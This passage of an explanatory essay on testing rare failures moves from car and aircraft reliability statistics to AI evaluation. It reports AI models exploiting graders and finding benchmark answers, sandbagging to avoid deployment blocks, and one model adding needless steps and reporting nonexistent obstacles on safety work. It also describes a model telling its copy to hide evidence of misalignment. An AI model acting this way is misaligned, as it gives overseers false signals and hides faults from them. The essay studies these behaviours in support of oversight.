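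Some of the inconsistency may come from the marking. A language model graded 90 of the tasks, and when Koc and colleagues had it judge 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. An attempt also had to meet every criterion to pass. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue but only 152 passed, mostly because the agent had not named the files behind its choice. A user who only wanted a restaurant would have been satisfied much more often than the agent passed.

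Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers. The best setup solved 85.2 per cent of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58.6 per cent all four times. Inconsistent marking cannot explain this gap, because a fixed script checks the results.

More accurate models may also be more consistent. *Consistency Amplifies* (Mehta, 2026) compared three models on only ten coding problems and found that the most accurate one also varied least from run to run. But Princeton University researchers who track agents found that over 24 months of model development, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on open-ended tasks.

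Easy questions are a separate test of consistency. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a benchmark of 544 elementary questions, such as reading the colours of letters in a neon sign, which models should answer correctly every time. Google says leading models have made significant progress on it in six months. A model with a perfect score could still have an error rate of about 0.55 per cent. If people asked it 100 million such questions a day, it would get about 550,000 wrong.

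### How many miles would prove a car safe

Car crashes are much rarer than failures on ShellBench. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Using the same bound, Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

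That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If some people do die, estimating the fleet's death rate well takes far more miles. The relative uncertainty of a count of *x* deaths is about 1.96 ÷ √*x*, so an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers is harder still. If their true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, the fleet of a hundred cars would have to drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take 518 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles. If none occurred, 3.9 million miles would be enough for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

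A regulator that insisted on this proof before allowing driverless cars might keep safer cars off the road for decades, while human drivers went on killing more than 30,000 Americans a year. Kalra and Paddock instead recommend combining road tests with simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot projects. They also recommend rules that regulators can revise as evidence comes in, and they accept that some uncertainty will remain when the public starts using the cars.

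### Older results on very high reliability

Engineers had faced the same problem with aircraft software, where the usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody could demonstrate such a rate by testing. Under the bound, a test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand.

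Redundancy is one possible way around this. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together only once in 100 million uses. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers cannot assume independence, and that demonstrating it at such low rates would take as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid. Separate teams may make the same mistake in the difficult parts of a problem.

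AI models can make the same mistakes too. In one ShellBench task, 214 of 531 submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. No model made more than 45 submissions, so at least five of the 12 models made the mistake. A company that uses one model to check another's payments may therefore get much less protection than it would calculate by multiplying the two models' failure rates.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and that every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is then:

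*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is one half. To have even odds of surviving a billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that none of the other evidence they considered, from similar systems, careful development, redundancy or mathematical proof, could support claims of one failure in a billion hours for complex software.

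### What the record of driverless cars shows

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has far more experience than any company had in 2016. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) uses police reports and state mileage figures to compare the cars with human drivers on 11 types of crash. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, which is more than enough to detect large differences in common crashes.

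A record of 56.7 million miles is too short to settle whether a fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over that distance. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 54 per cent chance of causing none. Even a record with no deaths would be compatible with a rate almost five times the human rate.

Waymo's own later figures, which run to March 2026, cover over 220 million miles and show 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than the human benchmark (Quartz, 2026). EVwire puts the difference at 45 crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about three where human drivers would have had 48. A count of three has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.8, so chance alone could hardly explain the gap. If the benchmark is right, the reduction is very probably more than 80 per cent.

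That result counts serious injuries and deaths together, so it doesn't establish a separate figure for deaths. Fewer serious crashes probably mean fewer deaths, unless the crashes that remain are unusually deadly. But even with no deaths, 220 million miles would fall short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by then, so it could cover 275 million in about 16 months. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

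There is also less evidence for individual cities. Waymo (2026) reports that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over the distance its cars had covered in Atlanta. A fleet no safer than that driver would have a 30 per cent chance of having no such crashes. Waymo did find statistically significant reductions in Atlanta in the more common crashes that cause any injury or set off an airbag.

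Outside researchers have confirmed part of the record. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers (reported in Streetsblog USA, 2026). For crashes of all kinds, the reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. Differences in which crashes people report to the police may explain some of that gap.

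All these results depend on where the cars drive. Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has already mapped, and the Waymo safety page uses human benchmarks for surface streets, which exclude motorways. The national death rate covers all roads, so comparing it with Waymo's miles gives only a rough idea of how much evidence there is. The software and service areas also changed as the miles accumulated. Much of this evidence came from the cars sharing roads with the public, so it could not have informed the decision to allow the cars on those roads.

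### Using what was known beforehand

Developers usually know more about a system than how many tests it has passed. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* criticises Kalra and Paddock for ignoring everything about a car except its accident-free miles. He argues that nobody would build a car without taking precautions, so a more realistic question is how much those miles add to the confidence the precautions justify.

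Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine the two. Suppose a model either has a flaw that makes it fail once in 10,000 uses or has no such flaw. A flawed model has about a 37 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. If careful development had reduced the chance of a flaw to 10 per cent before testing, the chance after a clean record is:

(0.10 × 0.37) ÷ (0.10 × 0.37 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 4 per cent

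If the chance of a flaw was 50 per cent beforehand, it is still 27 per cent after the model passes the same tests. If the flaw causes a failure only once in a million uses, passing barely lowers the original 10 per cent chance, because a flawed model would pass 99 times in 100.

Prior evidence can therefore support a stronger claim than testing alone, but the claim is only as reliable as that evidence. The same contributor acknowledges that strong claims are still hard to prove. For an AI model, much of the prior evidence comes from the developer, and outsiders may disagree about how much weight it deserves. Aircraft engineers can point to earlier aircraft of similar design, but a new AI model may differ from its predecessor in ways nobody understands.

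### Forecasting from near misses

Flood engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from the distribution of the highest floods in a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) applies the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to language models.

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a given unwanted answer. A tester can sometimes calculate this probability from the model's probabilities for each word, even when it is far too small for the answer to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They extend this line to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger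 set is to produce the unwanted answer.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. The tenfold increase in prompts has cut the exponent by a third, from 9 (one in 10⁹) to 6 (one in 10⁶). If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a one-in-10,000 chance, the worst of 100,000 about one in 460, and the worst of a million about one in 60. The tester may never have seen the model give such instructions, but she has good reason to expect that it will after release.

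Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could predict unwanted behaviour in up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. This goes well beyond the 3/*n* bound, which uses only the fact that no failure occurred, not how close the model came to one. But the tester has to assume that the line stays straight beyond her data and that users will write prompts like the ones in her sample. She also has to decide in advance which behaviour to look for, because a forecast about poisons doesn't cover the risk that the model might delete someone's files.

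### Searching for failures

Adversarial search, the method used by red-teamers and OpenAI's automated auditors, can find a failure in an afternoon that random testing might miss in a million attempts, but it doesn't estimate the failure rate. The input that caused the failure might never occur in ordinary use, so treating it as typical could be a false alarm. A search that finds nothing may be reassuring if the searcher was skilled and had plenty of time, but no formula like 3/*n* converts that effort into an upper limit on the failure rate.

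A tester can better estimate how often a model fails by combining the search with records of use. Suppose a search reveals that a model gives dangerous advice when users mention two particular medicines together. The tester can write a few hundred questions about the two medicines and measure how often the model fails on them. If it fails on a fifth, and such questions make up 5 in every million conversations according to the records, the model will give the dangerous advice about once in a million conversations, or 100 times a day if it has 100 million conversations a day. Random testing would need about 3 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. The tester's estimate still leaves out every kind of failure that the search did not find.

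## Systems that recognise the test or are tuned to it

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted measuring equipment to two Volkswagen diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Both models had passed the US emissions test, in which a car on rollers follows a fixed pattern of speeds. On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times.

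The US Environmental Protection Agency announced the cause in September 2015. Software in the cars monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched the official test, during which nobody turns the wheel, the software ran the pollution controls in full, and otherwise it cut them back. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

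The laboratory's instruments had measured the exhaust correctly, and repeating the test would have given the same clean result. The researchers noticed the problem only because they tested the cars in a way the software did not recognise. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know how that ability affects its behaviour.

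### Five problems with different effects

People often confuse this problem with four others, which affect results in different ways.

| Problem | What happens | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model saw the test questions or answers during training | The score is too high, but only on those questions |
| Tuning to the test | The developer trains the model, or picks a version, to do well on a known test | The score may rise more than performance in real use |
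| Exploiting the scorer | The model gets a pass without doing the task | The score is too high, unless testers notice and correct for it |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises the test as a test | The result may rise, fall or stay the same |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately does worse than it can | The score is too low |

Whether a wrong score reassures or alarms people depends on what the test measures. A medical chatbot that has memorised the answers to a licensing exam will look safer than it is, while one that has memorised the answers to a test about dangerous viruses may look more dangerous than it is. Sandbagging, or deliberately scoring low, has the opposite effect on each test.

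Contamination inflates test scores. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of a test and can work out 60 per cent of the rest, it will score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68 per cent. Testers can detect this by writing new questions of the same kind, on which the model should score about 60 per cent. The developer may have done nothing dishonest, because popular benchmarks are widely available online and models learn from text collected there.

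A developer can also raise a score without exposing the model to the answers, by training it on thousands of similar questions or by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. On a test of 500 questions, a score of about 70 per cent has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If a developer tests 20 versions that would each score 70 per cent on average, and chance affects each score separately, the best score will average about 74 per cent. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to Chatbot Arena in April 2025 was optimised for conversation and differed from the one it released to the public, so the ranking was a poor guide to the model people could download.

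Training for a test can also produce a real improvement. After its long-running model misbehaved inside the company, OpenAI built tests from the incidents and worked to improve the model's results. It reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. The tests resembled the work the model would do, so it was less likely to improve on the tests without also improving at the work. A developer can check whether an improvement is real by keeping some tests out of training and comparing the scores on those with the scores on the tests used in training.

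### One model, three time horizons

A model exploits the scorer when it passes a test in a way the test's designers did not intend. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit group that tests AI models, found so much of this behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably estimate the model's capabilities. In its intermediate submissions for some tasks, the model hid code that revealed information about the tests used to mark it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same scaffold.

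METR had been trying to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is not how long a model can keep running. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. The result depended on what METR did with the attempts in which it caught the model cheating:

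| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same test could support three very different conclusions about GPT-5.6. An estimate of 11.3 hours put it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. An estimate of over 270 hours meant it could do tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating gave a third result, but METR then had no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

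METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement, and which one comes closest depends on the decision. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because cheating does not produce the software. That method may give too low a figure for an official who wants to know the most the model could do, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcuts had not existed. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did. Cheating does show some skill at breaking into software, but a time horizon measures that skill poorly.

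METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can also influence the amount of cheating. METR could correct only for the cheating it detected, so any it missed would have raised even the lowest estimate.

METR still reached a conclusion about the risk from GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond existing ones at software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. A minister would have learned more from this judgement than from the time horizon.

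A model can recognise a test and exploit it in the same attempt. The BrowseComp benchmark tests how well models find information on the web. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and obtained the answers. Removing the benchmark from the training data would not have prevented this, because the model found the answers during the test.

### Measuring whether a model can recognise a test

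The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly between tests and real use, and also between ordinary chats and work by AI agents. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they asked nine models the question in five wordings, and two human reviewers did the same task for comparison.

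The score is the area under the curve, the measure that the Michigan researchers used for the sepsis model, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' work, where the human reviewers scored 0.996. Chats were harder to classify, with the best models scoring between 0.71 and 0.77 and the humans 0.81.

Some models could also identify a test's purpose. When told that a transcript came from a test and asked whether the test concerned safety or capability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly 93 per cent of the time. The models noticed formatting and artificial web pages, and the strongest ones sometimes named the benchmark. They also guessed "test" too often, so a model may sometimes treat a real user as a tester.

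Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, improved the method and applied it to 12 newer models. They gave each model 746 transcripts and asked up to five questions about each one. The score for a transcript is the share of questions to which the model answers "test":

P(eval) = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ) ÷ *K*

Here *K* is the number of questions, and each *v* is 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use". If a model answers "test" to four questions out of five, the transcript scores 0.8. On the scale that Needham and colleagues used, the 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest.

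Li and colleagues found that earlier measurements could mislead in two ways. Questions that work well for one model may work badly for another, and using the same set for every model can lower a score by up to 0.08. The results also depend on which model wrote the transcripts. When six models judged one another's conversations, all six rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 most like real use. A study that draws its real conversations mostly from Claude may therefore rank models differently from one that draws them from GPT.

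These scores measure an ability under favourable conditions, because the researchers ask outright whether a situation is a test. They do not show how often a model considers this on its own while working, and a score of 0.89 does not mean that a model spots 89 per cent of tests. But a model's behaviour in tests could be misleading even if it did not spot every one. If it behaved well whenever a situation looked suspicious, it could pass most tests and still misbehave in the real situations that looked most ordinary.

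### Spoken and unspoken awareness

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and testers can search it for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of runs in some tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

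A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so written remarks give only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests. Models that do not reason in writing mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but Li and colleagues note that these models do not clearly behave as if unaware of being tested.

A fall in how often models mention being tested is therefore hard to interpret. According to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised as many and mentioned fewer. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He argues that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, often without saying so.

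Anthropic similarly accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company adds that the models may have a better understanding of how people monitor them than researchers think, which would weaken confidence that they cannot exploit gaps in the monitoring.

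### Reasoning about graders and monitors

A model can reason about who might check its work without deciding whether it is in a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use the word metagaming for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge their characters would not have. In one of their examples, a model was told not to use code for a calculation. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that a monitor might see it, and decided to obey.

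Schoen, of Apollo, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training. During a stage meant to improve its abilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The training tasks at this stage included no alignment tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because in at least one of the tests metagaming increased steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

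More metagaming did not reliably make the model behave better. In one test, a fictional safety board asks the model for a copy of private answers it has already given, and testers check whether the model changes them. The model reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it began.

OpenAI later gave o3 safety training, with mixed effects on metagaming. On an impossible programming task, the rate of metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest about records or to leave its reasoning about the grader unwritten.

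Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. Reviewers checked only cases that a monitor had flagged, so the real rates may be higher.

### Worse behaviour in the test than in use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that AI models had lower success rates in a safety test than in similar situations from real use. Their study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published by OpenAI on 3 November 2026, examined how six models respond when they come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in the middle of a long task. People who worry about evaluation awareness usually expect models to do better in tests than in real use, as Volkswagen's cars did better in the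 test than on the road.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models respected warnings less often in a test than in real cases taken from anonymised Codex records, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. With gaps of that size, a model that respected half the warnings in the test would respect about 60 to 87 per cent of them in real use, so the test would overstate how often it ignores them.

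The models wrote in their reasoning that the case was an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. The rates for real cases are far higher than those Schoen and Nitishinskaya found, perhaps because every case in the November study involved the kind of obstacle that might prompt a model to think about tests. The two studies also used different models.

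How the model interpreted the test mattered more. Its success rate was 46.1 per cent overall, but 61.3 per cent when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. The rate was only 22.8 per cent when it inferred nearly the opposite, that the test was about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. This low rate makes sense, because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will ignore it to pass the test it thinks it is taking.

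These percentages show only an association. A better model might be more likely both to guess the objective and to respect warnings. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment that varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Success rates changed substantially when they named an objective, rising if it was the right one and falling if it was wrong. The models with the largest gaps between test and use also stated a wrong objective most often.

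Hsu and Arnesen warn that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately. If the real warnings were clearer or easier to obey, that would account for some of the gap. They also caution that six models are too few for firm conclusions. OpenAI has an interest in the result, since it suggests that the company's products behave better than its tests indicate.

The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that models with higher scores also tended to behave better in real use, although six models are enough to show only a rough tendency. The scores could therefore help a buyer choose between two of the models, but a regulator using them to set a minimum standard for deployment would have relied on the wrong numbers. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between test results and behaviour in real use, which would let it correct forecasts based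 on the test.

The study counts against the assumption that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. It does not rule out a model that hides a dangerous aim, because six averages from ordinary coding sessions would not reveal one. Such a model might respect warnings in tests and in nearly all real work, and misbehave only in a rare situation that offered a large gain.

### Deliberate underperformance

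A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the model did its best. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's Risk Report warns that people could instruct a model to do worse on such tests for a time, or that the model could choose to, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, the model answers questions after learning that a score above a certain level will block its deployment. A version of o3 from late in its capabilities training deliberately underperformed in 1.7 per cent of samples. The version that OpenAI released did so in 10.8 per cent, and the rate of metagaming had risen from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. The researchers also tried a variant in which a low score would block deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only when the model had a reason to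 score badly.

It is often hard to show that poor performance is deliberate. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra performed badly on some AI safety tasks. Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

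OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of matching programming tasks, one described as safety research and the other as capabilities research. Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria for the safety tasks and about 16 per cent for the capabilities tasks. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown no such pattern.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI says the company has no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests a simpler explanation, that the model treats the tasks as suspect but avoids refusing them openly. Safety research often involves studying deception or attacks, so a model trained to be cautious might underperform on it. Even if he is right, a quiet refusal on a test of dangerous knowledge would still produce a low score, which the developer could mistake for inability.

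Small drops in score can raise the same doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and Mowshowitz worries that it may have been sandbagging. Chance or stricter refusals could explain the drop equally well. A tester can investigate by briefly training a copy of the model on correct answers to similar questions. If the copy's score rises far more than such brief training could explain, the model probably already had the knowledge.

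### Would current tests catch a misaligned model?

In July 2026, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked how likely current tests are to catch a misaligned model, and how anyone could know. That probability determines the likelihood ratio of a clean result. If most misaligned models would pass, a clean result is about as uninformative as a pass on the regulator's lenient test.

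*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that measuring this catch rate directly would mean putting an advanced system in situations where it could do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how far the results apply to the system.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed incidents inside the company and told METR about them. METR finds some reassurance in this, as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more worrying tendencies, such as a systematic pursuit of power. It gives some credit to OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its reasoning.

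The argument works if dangerous misbehaviour would be about as visible as cheating. Catching many cases of cheating shows that testers are looking, but, as METR recognises, it does not show how much better-hidden misbehaviour they miss. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more worried if future models appear to misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection. Better results could then mean either that a model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better, and METR believes that outside testers cannot tell which before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

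If a model behaves differently mainly because it recognises tests, more realistic tests would help. AISI built software for testing whether models sabotage research. Models could not reliably tell real tasks run through the software from the originals, but they could still recognise some of the scenarios AISI had created to tempt them. This may be hard to avoid, because a test has to include a chance to sabotage something important, which assistants rarely get in ordinary work.

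AISI found no sabotage by three Anthropic models, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5. It cautions that its method might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. Williams and colleagues found that models showed about as much evaluation awareness in deployment simulation as in real use, but the simulation's replays contain only the temptations that past users happened to create.

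Researchers come closest to measuring the catch rate directly when they train a model to have a known fault and ask other people to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in an automatic grader while hiding that aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim. The fourth could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data.

With a few hundred models containing planted flaws, testers could estimate how often they catch each kind of flaw. They would still have to argue that real flaws resemble the planted ones. Planted flaws are ones researchers know how to create, and the training that produces them may leave traces that an accidental flaw would not. A real flaw could also be easier to find if the model has not been trained to hide it. The catch rate for planted flaws might therefore be higher or lower than the rate for real ones.

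Internal measurements can provide evidence of test awareness that does not depend on what a model writes. When a model processes text, it produces patterns of numbers called activations. Li and colleagues describe research on Llama 3.3 in which a linear probe, a simple formula applied to these numbers, distinguished tests from real use. In other experiments, researchers changed safety-related behaviour by strengthening or suppressing the patterns associated with test awareness. A tester can therefore check whether a model that behaves well in a test still does so when its awareness is suppressed.

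A good result would be more convincing than good behaviour alone, but the probe may be detecting something other than the model's recognition of a test, such as the test's style, and the two would be hard to tell apart. Suppressing the pattern could also disturb other behaviour, which might make a harmless model seem dangerous. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model against such probes could teach it to evade them, so developers who want to keep measuring with a probe should keep it out of training.

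Since each method has gaps, developers combine them. Anthropic says it intends to maintain parallel lines of argument instead of relying on realistic tests alone. As with redundant software, the benefit depends on whether the methods fail for different reasons. If they all fail when a model recognises that it is being watched, three methods may catch hardly more misaligned models than one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives this as one reason why overall safety is hard to judge even with plenty of evidence.

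An assessment at OpenAI will face the same problem. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will spend four months there examining four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If monitors cannot detect that reasoning, finding no attempts during internal use will be much weaker evidence that there were none.

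## Wrong explanations of why a system fails

Suppose the hospital's scan program misses 5 per cent of bleeds in adults but 20 per cent in infants. The vendor assumes that the program was trained on too few infant scans, so it trains the program on 500 more, and the program then passes a new test on infants. But the real cause was noise in the images from a portable scanner, which staff use for nearly all infants. The retrained program can handle that noise in infant scans, but it still misses bleeds in the few adults scanned on the same machine. Nobody looks for the problem any more, because the vendor has reported it as solved.

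The original test correctly detected the failure, but the vendor guessed wrong about its cause. The vendor's retest could not reveal this mistake because it covered only the patients in whom the vendor had first seen the problem.

Anthropic produced a real example in November 2025, which Mowshowitz describes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments, which are sets of automatically marked tasks. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with bad actors, fake good intentions and sabotage research. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent, so a developer who ran only the chat tests would have thought the training had fixed the problem.

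### Many models with the same score

Developers usually test a model on examples that they kept out of training but that are of the same kind as the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out that many different models can do equally well on such a test. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce any of these models. The equation *x* + *y* = 10 is underspecified in the same way, because someone who checks only the total cannot tell 5 + 5 from 1 + 9.

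The usual test estimates a model's average error on data like the training data:

*R*(*f*) = E[*ℓ*(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

Here *f* is the model, *X* is an input such as a scan, *Y* is the correct answer, *ℓ* is the penalty for a wrong output, and E is the average over all inputs. Two models can have the same *R*(*f*) even if one relies on signs of disease and the other on the brand of scanner. Which one the developer gets may depend on the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details of training, such as the model's starting values.

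Misleading training data cause a different problem from underspecification, in which copies of a program trained in the same way can behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues describe a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought cancerous. Any copy that made full use of the training photographs would use the ink, since it helped predict the diagnosis in those photographs.

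A developer can use this difference to investigate a failure. It can train ten copies that differ only in the random seed and give each a stress test, which checks for a particular weakness. The test might compare results across groups of patients, use images from another source, or alter one feature of an image to see whether the diagnosis changes. If all ten copies fail in the same way, the training data probably favour the wrong feature, and more data of the same kind are unlikely to help. If some copies pass, the data allowed a better solution, and the developer can select one of those copies or change the training to favour it. It will then need a new stress test, because a copy chosen for passing the old one may have passed by luck.

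D'Amour and colleagues applied this kind of experiment to computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from patient records, and found underspecification in all of them. A vendor that retrains its product with a new random seed may therefore change the product's behavior in hospitals without changing its test score.

### Signs of the hospital instead of the disease

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but is not reliably connected to what the model is supposed to detect. In 2018, Zech and colleagues reported that a program for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. In 2020, several research groups announced programs that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately.

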